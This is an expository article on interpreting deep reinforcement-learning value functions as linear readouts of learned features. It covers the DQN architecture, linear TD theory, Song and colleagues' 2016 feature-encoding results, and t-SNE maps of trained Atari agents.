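# Reading a deep value function as a linear readout of learned features

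## Value functions, learned features and the final linear layer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many of these programs contain a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly used deep neural networks to learn value functions. The final step of these networks is usually to multiply each activation of the last hidden layer by a weight and add up the products.

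A deep value function can be read as two parts. The earlier layers turn raw input, such as the pixels of a video game, into a list of features. The final layer computes a weighted sum of those features. This is linear value approximation, which researchers understood well long before deep learning. A weighted sum is one of the easiest functions to analyze, so this reading appeals to anyone who wants to know why a trained agent rates one situation above another. However, all the difficulty of explaining the network may now lie in explaining the features.

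### Rewards and values

The program that acts is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* s, and picks an action a. The environment answers with a new state and a single number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. As Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem up, the goal is a policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

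R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A gridworld example in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows how value differs from immediate reward. The agent moves at random on a five-by-five board, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It receives a reward of 10 for leaving square A, 5 for leaving square B, and −1 for bumping into the edge. The value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the agent lands next to an edge and is likely to bump into it. The value of B is 5.3, slightly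 more than its immediate reward, because the agent lands on a square with a positive expected return.

An agent can use Q to choose an action without knowing where its actions lead, by computing one number per action and taking the action with the largest number. It would need that knowledge to act on V alone, so Q appears more often than V below.

Values also satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Most learning algorithms use this equation for *bootstrapping*, which means training a state's value estimate towards a target made up of the observed reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. The *Bellman error* is the gap between the two sides of the equation when estimates replace the true values.

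### Linear value approximation with hand-made features

For a small problem the agent can keep a table with one value per state. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ states, so a table is hopeless there, and the agent needs a formula that carries over from states it has met to states it has not. The simplest useful formula is linear:

V(s) = w·φ(s) + b = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s) + b

Here φ(s) is a list of d numbers, called *features*, that describe the state s. The agent learns the weights w and the constant b. If the features of many states are stacked as the rows of a *feature matrix* Φ, then Φw + b gives the values of all those states at once.

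Before deep learning, people designed φ by hand. For a mobile robot, Sutton and Barto suggest features for location, remaining battery power and recent sonar readings. They also describe a general method called tile coding. In one example, four 4×4 grids cover a two-dimensional state space, each slightly offset from the others. Each of the 64 cells has its own feature, equal to 1 if the state falls in that cell and 0 otherwise. For any state, exactly four features equal 1, one per grid, so the state's value is the sum of four weights. The value is linear in the weights but can vary in complicated ways across the state space, because the features are nonlinear functions of the state.

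Learning is simple too. After each step the algorithm nudges every weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own feature:

w ← w + α · (target − V(s)) · φ(s)

where α is a small step size. Simplicity of this kind is the reason that most convergence results in the field concern fixed features.

The method's weakness is that a linear formula cannot represent interactions between its features. Sutton and Barto give the example of balancing a pole on a cart. High angular velocity is bad if the pole already leans far over, because it is about to fall, but good if the pole is nearly upright, because it is righting itself. With one feature for angle and another for velocity, no choice of weights can express this, so the designer has to notice the interaction and add a feature for the combination. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes choosing features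 as "often a difficult engineering problem" under *Reinforcement Learning with Features*. For raw images, nobody can specify by hand which combinations of several thousand pixels mean that a ball is about to slip past a paddle.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first paper on the deep Q-network, opens by describing how most successful applications of reinforcement learning to vision and speech had combined hand-crafted features with a linear value function or policy. The 2013 network took raw pixels instead, and it beat all earlier methods on six of the seven Atari games tested. In *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna presents this step as a small change to the linear method: the network still computes a weighted sum, but it learns the features along with the weights.

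### The deep Q-network, layer by layer

In 2015 a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih published a larger version, which became the template for much of the later work. The team used the same architecture for 49 Atari games, training a separate network from random weights for each game.

An Atari game draws 210×160 pixels in 128 colours. The team reduced each frame to an 84×84 grid of brightness values and stacked the four most recent frames, so the input is 84×84×4, or 28,224 numbers. The stacking matters because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. This stack serves as the network's state s, although in some games four frames do not show everything.

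The next three layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. According to Sutton and Barto, the layers produce 32 maps of 20×20 responses, then 64 maps of 9×9, then 64 maps of 7×7. Every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the rectifier max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

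The last of these layers has 64×7×7 = 3,136 units, which all feed a layer of 512 units, also with rectifiers. Those 512 units all feed the output layer, which has one unit for each of the 18 possible joystick actions. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, without a rectifier, so that the network can predict negative returns as well as positive ones.

Now cut the network just before the output. Call everything up to and including the 512 units the *encoder*, and write φ(s) for the 512 activations that it produces from input s. The layer with those 512 units is the *last hidden layer*; many papers say "penultimate layer". Call the output layer the *readout*. It holds one weight vector w_a and one constant b_a per action, and so

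Q(s,a) = w_a·φ(s) + b_a

This is an identity, so it holds exactly for every input and every setting of the weights. The network is highly nonlinear in the pixels, but all of the nonlinearity is in φ.

The readout has only 9,216 weights (512 × 18), while the connections into the 512 units alone number about 1.6 million (3,136 × 512). Anyone with a copy of the trained network can run an input through it and list the 512 products φᵢ(s)·w_{a,i} for an action a. These products, called the features' *contributions*, fully account for how the features produce that action's value. Because a rectified activation is never negative, a nonzero contribution always has the same sign as its weight, so a given feature can only raise a given action's value or only lower it, whatever the input.

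Training also resembles the older method. When the agent takes action a, the error between its estimate and the target changes w_a by the linear rule above, with the 512 activations in place of hand-made features. But the same error also passes back through w_a into the encoder and changes φ, so the readout of a deep Q-network works on features that shift a little at every update, while a linear learner's features stay fixed. The description "linear value approximation on learned features" therefore fits the network at any one moment better than it fits the whole of training.

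### The identity and the interpretation

When a network's final layer is linear, Q is linear in the last hidden layer even if the network is untrained and has random weights, or if its encoder scrambles the input into noise. This linearity therefore cannot by itself be evidence that the layer contains anything worth calling a feature.

People usually add a more interesting claim, that the 512 activations are meaningful in roughly the way "remaining battery power" is. Textbook descriptions can easily suggest this. Sutton and Barto describe each unit of a deep network as providing a feature, and the training of hidden layers as a way to create features suited to the problem without designing them by hand. There is good evidence for part of this claim. On five games, Mnih's team compared the full network with a single linear layer that received the same stacked frames. This kept the linear readout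 but removed the encoder, so φ(s) was just the pixels. The full network did much better on all five. Across the larger set of games, it also outscored the best earlier learning systems, including a linear method with hand-designed Atari features, on all but six.

Such comparisons show that the learned features are jointly useful, since a weighted sum of them predicts returns far better than a weighted sum of pixels. They don't show whether feature 207 on its own represents anything a person could name. It might respond to half a dozen unrelated situations, and the readout might use other features to cancel the unwanted responses. Single features may not even be the right thing to study, because one can replace the features with linear combinations of them, adjust the weights to match, and get the same values.

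### Explaining a value and explaining a choice

Suppose that the features *are* meaningful. Even then the contributions need careful handling, as a toy case with three features and two actions makes clear. Let the constants be zero, and let

φ(s) = (1, 0.5, 2), w_left = (2, 0, 1), w_right = (1, 4, 1).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
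| Contribution to right | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Right minus left | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent goes right because the value of going right is 5 and the value of going left is 4. Features 2 and 3 each add 2 to the value of going right, so they are equally important in explaining why it is 5. But feature 3 doesn't explain why the agent goes right *rather than left*, because it also adds 2 to the value of going left. If feature 3 is set to zero, the values fall to 3 for right and 2 for left, and the agent still goes right. If feature 2 is set to zero instead, the values become 3 for right and 4 for left, and the agent goes left.

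The bottom row follows from subtracting one identity from the other:

Q(s,right) − Q(s,left) = (w_right − w_left)·φ(s)

The difference between the two weight vectors is (−1, 4, 0), so feature 3 contributes nothing to the preference between the two actions. A preference can be split into feature contributions as exactly as a value can, using differences of weights instead of the weights themselves. Many features in a real game would probably behave like feature 3. For example, being about to lose a life is bad under every joystick action, so a feature that tracked it could dominate all 18 values while barely affecting the choice among them.

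The part of Q that matters to choice is the action's *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is its value relative to what the agent can expect in that state anyway. Arulkumaran and colleagues compare subtracting V(s) to removing the average level from a signal, and note that learning that one action beats another is easier than learning the full return of either. An analyst who presents the largest contributions to Q as the agent's reasons for acting has not subtracted V(s), which is the same for every action in that state.

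### Most directions in feature space do not reach the output

The 512 activations are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A readout with a single output, V(s) = w·φ(s) + b, depends only on the point's position along the direction of w. Moving the point any distance at right angles to w does not change the value, so the activations for two states can differ along 511 independent directions with no effect on V.

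With n actions there are n weight vectors, which span at most n dimensions of the feature space. For the deep Q-network, that is at most 18 of 512, so at least 494 dimensions have no effect on any value. The choice of action depends only on the differences between weight vectors, which span at most 17 dimensions.

The toy case has three features and two actions, so the features can change in at least one direction without changing either action's value. Here that direction is (4, 1, −8), whose product with w_left is 8 + 0 − 8 = 0 and with w_right is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Subtracting a tenth of it from the features (1, 0.5, 2) gives (0.6, 0.4, 2.8). All three features change, the last by 40%, but the values are still 4 and 5.

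Training does not necessarily remove variation in directions the readout doesn't use. The error reaches the encoder only through the weight vector of the action taken, so at any moment training puts no direct pressure on how the features vary in other directions. The encoder also starts from random weights, which spread information about the input across many directions. The weight vectors themselves change direction during training, so a direction that matters early may stop mattering later. Counting dimensions shows only that there is plenty of room for variation that the readout ignores, so how much of it real features contain has to be measured.

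A *probe* is a small predictor fitted to a network's hidden activations after training, and the network itself does not use it. A probe may recover the position of an enemy ship from φ(s) with high accuracy, but the features may encode that position only in directions that the readout ignores, in which case it does not affect the values. Checking this requires comparing the probe's direction with the readout's weight vectors.

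### Other kinds of value head

The deep Q-network is the simplest case. Later designs changed the last few layers (the *head*), which also changed the identity. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places dueling, categorical and quantile networks among the direct successors of the deep Q-network. The other rows of the table cover designs from board games, control with continuous actions, and *actor-critic* agents, which learn both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic).

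| Head | How the value arises | What becomes of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A over the actions, with V and A on separate hidden layers | Exact, on the two sets of features joined end to end; only the features behind A affect the choice |
| Categorical return distribution | One linear score per range of returns; a softmax turns the scores into probabilities; Q is the resulting mean | Linear only up to the softmax |
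| Quantile head | One linear output for each of several fixed quantiles of the return; Q is their average | Exact, with the average of the quantiles' weight vectors |
| Tanh output, as in AlphaZero | V(s) = tanh(w·φ(s) + b) | Linear before the tanh; the ranking of states survives |
| Critic with the action as input | Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + b | Exact, but the features depend on the action and all actions share one weight vector |
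| Actor-critic with a shared encoder | V(s) = w·φ(s) + b; the policy has its own outputs on the same φ(s) | Exact for V, but V does not pick the action |

In the categorical case, the softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The features' contributions still add up for the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, but no longer for Q. The usual version of this head has 51 ranges of returns for each of 18 actions, which makes 918 weight vectors for 512 features, so it is no longer guaranteed that some direction goes unused.

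The tanh squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, which suits a game that ends in a loss or a win. A feature that contributes 1 before the tanh raises the value from 0.46 to 0.91 if the rest of the sum is 0.5, but only from 0.96 to 0.995 if the rest is 2. The size of a contribution is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the value unless one also knows how decided the position already is.

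A critic that takes the action as input applies the same weights to every action, unlike the toy example, where the two actions shared their features and had different weights. Its preference for right over left is w·(φ(s,right) − φ(s,left)), so explaining the choice requires looking at what the encoder does differently when the action changes.

With a shared encoder, the policy may use directions that the value readout ignores, and a study of V alone would miss them. Networks also differ in how much the policy and value share. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, Sutton and Barto count 41 convolutional layers before the network splits, and 44 layers in all on the way to the value. The value head therefore has three layers of its own, and its final weights act on features that it does not share with the policy. In smaller actor-critic agents, and in many language models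 with an added value head, a single linear layer computes the value directly from the shared features.

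## Applying the theory of linear value functions to deep networks, up to 2016

If the last layer of a deep value network is a linear value function on learned features, then decades of theory about linear value functions might apply to it. In 2016 a group at Duke University proposed applying this theory to deep networks and found that part of it does not carry over. They started from theory about a simpler learner, whose features never change.

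### Where temporal-difference learning settles

*Temporal-difference learning* is the linear update rule from the previous section with a bootstrapped target. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is r + γ w·φ(s′). (A separate constant b is unnecessary because one feature can be fixed at 1.) If the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. The Bellman equation for all states at once is V = R + γPV, where P is the matrix of those probabilities and R is the list of expected rewards, one per state.

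A linear learner usually cannot satisfy this equation. Its estimates all have the form Φw, and together they form a flat subspace with one dimension per feature, inside a space with one dimension per state. If the learner starts from an estimate Φw and looks one step ahead, the result R + γPΦw generally lies outside the subspace. The best it can do is take the nearest point inside, the *projection*, written Π. So learning settles where

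Φw = Π(R + γPΦw)

"Nearest" here means that the distance is weighted by how often the agent visits each state. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that temporal-difference learning converges to this point with probability one if the features are linearly independent, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent learns from states in the order it visits them.

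The proof depends on how each step changes the distance between any two lists of values. Averaging over next states cannot increase this distance, and discounting then multiplies it by γ. Projecting onto a flat subspace cannot increase it either. Each round of looking ahead and projecting therefore multiplies the distance by at most γ, so repeated rounds converge to a single point.

That point is usually not ΠV, the best approximation to the true values that the features allow. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded how much worse it can be:

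‖Φw − V‖ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · ‖ΠV − V‖

With γ = 0.99, the error could be 100 times the smallest possible one. Other versions of the algorithm use longer stretches of observed reward before relying on an estimate, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how long these are. For these versions the factor is (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which is about 11 for λ = 0.9 and exactly 1 for λ = 1.

The bound for one-step learning is looser than it needs to be. In a footnote, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a sharper one, which has a short proof in this case. The error Φw − V splits into two perpendicular parts: ΠV − V, which sticks out of the subspace, and Φw − ΠV, which lies within it. Since looking ahead and projecting shrink distances by γ, the part within the subspace is at most γ times the whole error. By Pythagoras,

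‖Φw − V‖² ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖² + γ²‖Φw − V‖²

which gives a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 for γ = 0.99. And if some weighted sum of the features equals V exactly, the error is zero.

These results assume that the subspace spanned by the features is fixed. Π is the projection onto that subspace, and ‖ΠV − V‖ measures how far the true values V are from it. When the encoder is also trained, every update changes the subspace, so there is no single contraction to iterate and no fixed minimum error to compare with.

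Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed an example in which a non-linear learner diverges. It has three states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. A single adjustable parameter moves the three estimates along an outward spiral. Looking one step ahead brings the estimates closer to zero but also rotates them, and the nearest point on the spiral is then further out than where they started, so the estimates grow without bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in this way.

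A deep Q-network breaks two more of the theorem's assumptions, because its policy keeps changing and it trains on random draws from a store of past experience. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that even a linear learner with fixed features can diverge if states are sampled at the wrong frequencies. So the theorem describes only where the readout would settle if someone froze the encoder and the policy and sampled states at the right frequencies.

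### A linear value function is also a linear model

Some reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values directly, while others first build a model of the environment and compute values from it. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) proved in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* that the two approaches produce the same values when both use linear functions of the same features.

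To build the model, fit two regressions. One finds weights u that predict the reward from the current features, so that Φu approximates R. The other finds a matrix M that predicts the expected next features, so that ΦM approximates PΦ. If the model were exactly right, the value weights would be

w = u + γMu + γ²M²u + …

or equivalently w = u + γMw. (The series converges only if M doesn't make the features grow too quickly, which Parr and colleagues note is not guaranteed.) But regression *is* projection: ΠR = Φu and ΠPΦ = ΦM. Substituting these into the fixed-point equation of temporal-difference learning gives Φw = Φu + γΦMw, which is the same equation for w. A linear learner that never fits a model therefore still ends up with the weights that the best linear model would have given it.

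This equivalence makes it possible to say where a Bellman error comes from. Let Δ_R = R − Φu be the error in predicting rewards, and Δ_Φ = PΦ − ΦM the error in predicting the next features. Then

R + γPΦw − Φw = (Φu + Δ_R) + γ(ΦM + Δ_Φ)w − Φw = Δ_R + γΔ_Φw

The Bellman error is the reward error plus the discounted feature-prediction error times the weights. The second term is a sum over features, so an unpredictable feature adds to the Bellman error only in proportion to its readout weight. If both errors are small and the weights are moderate, the Bellman error is small, and the largest error in the values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ.

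The converse is false, because the two kinds of error can cancel. Parr and colleagues point to the case where the only feature is the true value function. For example, suppose state A leads to state B with reward 0, state B leads to itself with reward 1, and γ = 0.5. With the two states weighted equally, the regressions give u = 0.4 and M = 1.2, so w = 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
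| True value, used as the only feature | 1 | 2 |
| Reward, actual and predicted | 0 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Next feature, actual and predicted | 2 and 1.2 | 2 and 2.4 |
| Reward error Δ_R | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Feature-prediction error Δ_Φ | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Bellman error, Δ_R + 0.5 · Δ_Φ · 1 | 0 | 0 |

The feature gives perfect values although it models both rewards and transitions poorly. In a deep network, the encoder could in principle compute the value itself and pass it on through a single unit. The readout would then be exactly linear and correct, but an analyst would learn nothing from it about why a state is good.

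Features can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting their own future well but not representing the reward. In an experiment on a version of blackjack, Parr and colleagues used features derived only from which states connect to which. Added in their usual order, these features predicted their own next values almost perfectly. The value estimates were still very poor, because the features could not express the reward until the last few of about 200 were added.

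### Reading a deep network as an encoder plus a linear value function

Song, Parr and colleagues (2016) applied these ideas to deep learning in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that deep reinforcement learning methods commonly have a linear output layer, and proposed interpreting everything before that layer as a feature encoder for linear value approximation. They hoped that the older theory would then give practitioners some insight, with the further benefit of "improving the interpretability of the results". Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) had already combined feature extraction with a relatively simple approximator in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*.

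Experimental work also hinted that the theory was relevant to deep networks. In 2015, Oh and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the next frames of Atari games, which led to better play. The decomposition above suggests a reason, since features that predict what comes next tend to have a low feature-prediction error.

The 2008 analysis covers V under a fixed policy, but an agent that chooses actions needs Q. Song and colleagues therefore gave Φ one row per state–action pair and let P hold the probabilities of the next pair. The decomposition keeps its form, but Δ_Φ is now the error in predicting the features of the next state–action pair. In one of the six published reviews of *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*, the reviewer complained that this repeats the earlier derivation line by line, with pairs in place of states. The complaint is fair about the algebra, and Parr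 and colleagues had already mentioned the substitution in 2008.

Song and colleagues gave an example to show why the next action matters. The state is a number x, and the only feature is φ(x) = x. Both actions leave x unchanged. One pays a reward of x, the other pays −x. For each action, the reward and the next state are perfectly linear in the feature. The best policy takes the action that pays x when x is positive and the action that pays −x when x is negative, so it earns |x| at every step, and the optimal value is

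V(x) = |x| / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the value is 30 at both x = 3 and x = −3. A weight that gives 30 at x = 3 gives −30 at x = −3, so no weight gives the correct value at both.

The value of always taking the same action is linear, 10x for one action and −10x for the other. The optimal value is not linear because the optimal policy switches actions at zero. The reviewer who complained about the algebra also called this example misguided, because the difficulty disappears if one starts with state-action pairs. That is true for the theorem, but in practice an agent's policy improves throughout training, and features that are good enough for one policy can be useless for a better one.

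A small non-linear encoder solves the problem with two rectified units, φ₁ = max(0, x) and φ₂ = max(0, −x), whose sum is |x|. The optimal action values are 10φ₁ + 8φ₂ for the action that pays x, and 8φ₁ + 10φ₂ for the other. At x = 3, these give the correct values, 30 and 24. So a hidden layer can make a value function linear in the features even when it is not linear in the input. However, modelling each action's rewards and transitions could not have revealed these features, because x alone already predicts both perfectly.

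### Why predicting the next input suffices for a linear encoder

Song and colleagues wanted a training target that would guarantee good features. Minimizing Δ_Φ directly is awkward because the features are both the predictors and what is predicted, so they chose to predict the next raw input, such as the next image.

Let A be the matrix of raw inputs, with one row per state–action pair and a separate block of columns for each action, and let the encoder be a matrix E, so that Φ = AE. Suppose that the features linearly predict both the expected next raw input and the reward. This means that there are matrices D_s and D_r with

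ΦD_s = PA and ΦD_r = R

Song and colleagues call such features *predictively optimal*, and proved that the linear fixed point on them has zero Bellman error. The proof follows from the decomposition in one line:

PΦ = P(AE) = (PA)E = (ΦD_s)E = Φ(D_sE)

The features therefore predict their expected next values perfectly, using the matrix D_sE, so Δ_Φ = 0. They also predict the reward perfectly, so Δ_R = 0. Both terms of the Bellman error are zero, and the values are exact.

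Behzadian and Petrik (2018), in *Feature Selection by Singular Value Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, object that practical problems almost never allow exact prediction, and that no bound on the Bellman error was known for encoders that allow only approximate prediction. The derivation above does give a rough bound. If the predictions of the next input are off by a small amount, then Δ_Φ is at most that amount times the size of E. But the Bellman error multiplies Δ_Φ by w, and the condition does not keep w small.

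### Why it does not suffice for a non-linear encoder

The proof depends on the step P(AE) = (PA)E, which means that encoding every possible next input and averaging the results is the same as averaging the inputs and encoding the average. This holds when the encoder is a matrix, but not for most non-linear encoders.

A case with five states is enough to see the damage. Let the input x be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, let the only feature be x², and let γ = 0.9. From 1 or −1 the next state is 2 or −2 with equal probability. From any other state it is 0. The reward is x². Then

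- the expected next input is 0 from every state, so the feature predicts it exactly, with weight 0;
- the feature predicts the reward exactly, with weight 1;
- the true values are 0 at x = 0, 4 at x = ±2, and 1 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.6 at x = ±1.

No multiple of x² can match these values, because x² is four times as large at 2 as at 1. From x = 1, the average next input is 0, and the square of that average is also 0, but the average of the squared next inputs is 4. The feature predicts the average next input perfectly but gives no information about its own next value.

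The same problem can arise without randomness. Suppose that x falls by 1 at every step, the reward is max(0, x), and the features are 1, x and max(0, x). Weighted sums of these features predict the reward and the next input exactly. But no weighted sum predicts the next value of the third feature, max(0, x − 1), because it bends at x = 1 and the weighted sums can bend only at x = 0.

Song and colleagues proved that the guarantee does not extend to non-linear encoders with a linear decoder. They called this surprising because one might expect the guarantee to cover deep networks with linear outputs. One reviewer found much of the paper a small step beyond the 2008 work, but thought this negative result was perhaps its most interesting.

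The argument holds if the features also linearly predict their own expected next values, so that PΦ = ΦM for some matrix M. This means that the features span an *invariant subspace* of P. The linear encoder's proof derived this condition, but here it is an assumption. Together with a linearly predictable reward, it again gives zero Bellman error. In the five-state case, adding a feature that equals 1 at x = ±1 and 0 elsewhere is enough. The expected next value of x² is 4 times the new feature, and the new feature's next value is always 0. The value function is then x² plus 3.6 times the new feature, which gives 4.6 at ±1 and 4 at ±2.

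Song and colleagues described this condition as "of questionable practicality". Ordinary training of a deep Q-network does not enforce it, and checking it exactly requires knowing P.

Later researchers did turn it into a training objective. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (2024) distinguishes training an encoder to predict the next state's features from training it to reconstruct the next observation. Reconstruction resembles the objective of Song and colleagues, while feature prediction is meant to satisfy the repaired condition. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues used feature prediction to build an agent called MR.Q. They trained features of state–action pairs to predict the reward and the next features linearly, and proved that the error in the values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the two prediction errors.

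Fujimoto and colleagues then depart from the theory in two ways. MR.Q predicts the features of the next state alone, because those of the next state-action pair depend on the agent's policy. It also takes its prediction targets from an older copy of the encoder, because an encoder can make its own features easy to predict by making them trivial. After these changes, Fujimoto and colleagues can no longer assume that the value is linear in the features, so they compute it with a non-linear function. MR.Q performed competitively across 118 environments with one set of hyperparameters. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, restate the same equivalence and a similar bound, test their agent on 80 environments, and also use a non-linear value function. In both agents, the linear theory helps guide what the encoder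 learns, but the value is no longer a weighted sum of the features.

### A pendulum and a blackjack table, from images

Song and colleagues used only linear models in their experiments. With a linear encoder, Q = AEw is a weighted sum of pixels for each action, so the encoder cannot represent anything beyond a linear function of the raw pixels. It compresses thousands of pixels into a few features so that a modest amount of data can determine the weights.

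In the pendulum task, the agent pushes a cart left or right, or does nothing, to keep a pole upright. It receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. The encoder received two successive greyscale images of 35×52 pixels each, 3,640 numbers in total, and reduced them to 50 features. The training data came from random actions. Song and colleagues tested each learned policy 100 times, counting 3,000 steps of balancing as a success, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

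For most training set sizes, up to 1,000 episodes, the encoder beat both a random projection of the same images and a standard set of hand-designed features, in steps balanced and in success rate. The hand-designed features were given the pole's true angle and angular velocity, which the encoder had to recover from the images.

Song and colleagues helped their method by changing the simulator so that the angular velocity always matched the difference between two successive angles, which made two images a complete description of the state. A reviewer suspected that the method would not work without this change, and asked whether they had tried stacking more frames, as the deep Q-network does. Behzadian and Petrik later ran the method on a similar cart-and-pole task with three frames and an unmodified simulator. On their larger training sets, it balanced the pole about as well as their own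 method, which was ten times faster with 600 training episodes.

Blackjack allowed a stricter comparison because it has only 203 states, so Song and colleagues could compute the optimal values exactly. They replaced each state with a picture of three handwritten digits, 2,352 pixels in all, and compared the encoder with the ideal features, one indicator per true state. With up to 6,000 training episodes, the encoder did better than the indicators. Song and colleagues explain that the compression had left fewer than 203 effective parameters, which helps when data are scarce. With more data, the indicators did better, as theory predicts.

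A reviewer pointed out that a random projection did nearly as well as the encoder when each digit always had the same image, so the results on that version of the task are weak evidence for learned features. When each digit could appear as any of ten images, both methods got worse, but the encoder beat the random projection by a wide margin.

These results show that predicting the next input and the reward can produce useful features from raw images. They don't test the proposed reading of deep networks, because none of the experiments used a deep network. Song and colleagues suggested that this reading could make results more interpretable, but they did not interpret a trained network.

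### Was a linear output typical?

The reviewer who disliked the algebra also questioned the premise that deep reinforcement learning typically uses a linear output layer, asking, "Beside DQN, what are other examples ?" The reviewer then asked about TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the early 1990s. TD-Gammon does not quite fit the premise because, as Sutton and Barto describe it, its output unit computed a weighted sum but then passed it through a sigmoid, a nonlinear function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

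Behzadian and Petrik repeated in 2018 that the last layer is "often" linear, but they cite Song and colleagues for it, so their statement isn't independent evidence. The designs in the previous section's table are better evidence. Four of the six value heads compute values as exact weighted sums of hidden activations, and the other two are linear until a fixed function at the end. So the premise has held up fairly well.

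## Maps of the last hidden layer of trained agents, from 2015

Unlike Song and colleagues, other researchers had already begun to interpret trained networks, by mapping the last hidden layer. They ran a trained deep Q-network on thousands of game states, recorded the 512 activations for each, and plotted the states as points on a plane. States with similar activations should be close together, so the map may show which situations the network treats alike.

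### How t-SNE draws a map

No flat map can preserve all the distances among points in a 512-dimensional space. The usual method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), gives priority to keeping close neighbours close. It works in four steps:

1. For each state i, turn distances into neighbour probabilities. The probability of state j is proportional to exp(−‖φ(sᵢ) − φ(sⱼ)‖² / 2σᵢ²). The width σᵢ differs from state to state, so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours, often around 30.
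2. Average the probability of j given i and of i given j, and rescale, to get one number pᵢⱼ for each pair.
3. Scatter the points at random on the plane. Compute a similar number qᵢⱼ for each pair, this time proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance on the map.
4. Move the points little by little to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) over all pairs.

The sum in the last step grows quickly if close neighbours land far apart on the map, but it barely depends on the exact distance between two unrelated states. The distance between separate clusters therefore means little. Cluster size also means little, because if an isolated group of states were twice as spread out in feature space, the widths σᵢ of its members would double too, and their neighbour probabilities and the map would stay the same.

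t-SNE also makes no use of the readout. Differences in directions that the readout ignores count as much as any others, so two states can lie far apart on the map for reasons that never reach the output.

### Why neighbours on the map have similar values

In their 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, Mnih's team drew a t-SNE map of states from the game Space Invaders and coloured each point by the network's value for that state. Most states close together on the map looked alike on screen, but some looked quite different and had similar predicted values. The team took this as a sign that the network had learned features useful for playing well.

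However, a linear readout makes it hard for neighbours to have different values. For any two states s and s′ and any action a,

|Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| = |w_a·(φ(s) − φ(s′))| ≤ ‖w_a‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

If two states have nearly the same features, they must have nearly the same values, unless the weights are very large. This is true even of an untrained network. Training strengthens the pattern, because each update pushes the features along the weight vector of the action taken, which spreads states out by value. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) saw a related effect in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. When they compared two agents with different objectives, most layers were very similar, but the last layer of the critic was not. A map with smoothly changing colours is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned any concept beyond value itself.

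The inequality doesn't require states of equal value to have similar features, so a map is more informative where it separates such states. In Space Invaders, the network gave high values both to screens full of aliens and to nearly cleared ones, because clearing a screen brings up a new full one. The two kinds of screen lay in different parts of the map, so the layer encoded more than the value.

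### Three Atari games

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) turned these maps into a method for studying an agent's policy. They trained deep Q-networks on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man, and recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 120,000 states. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then ran t-SNE.

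They also wrote code to extract attributes from the screen, such as the ball's position or the number of lives left. They could colour the map by value, by time or by any of these attributes, and click on a point to see its screen. They used these views to pick out clusters by hand and follow the agent's path from one cluster to the next. Where a group of clusters had a clear entrance and exit, they described it as an *option*, which is a smaller policy with its own rules for starting and stopping.

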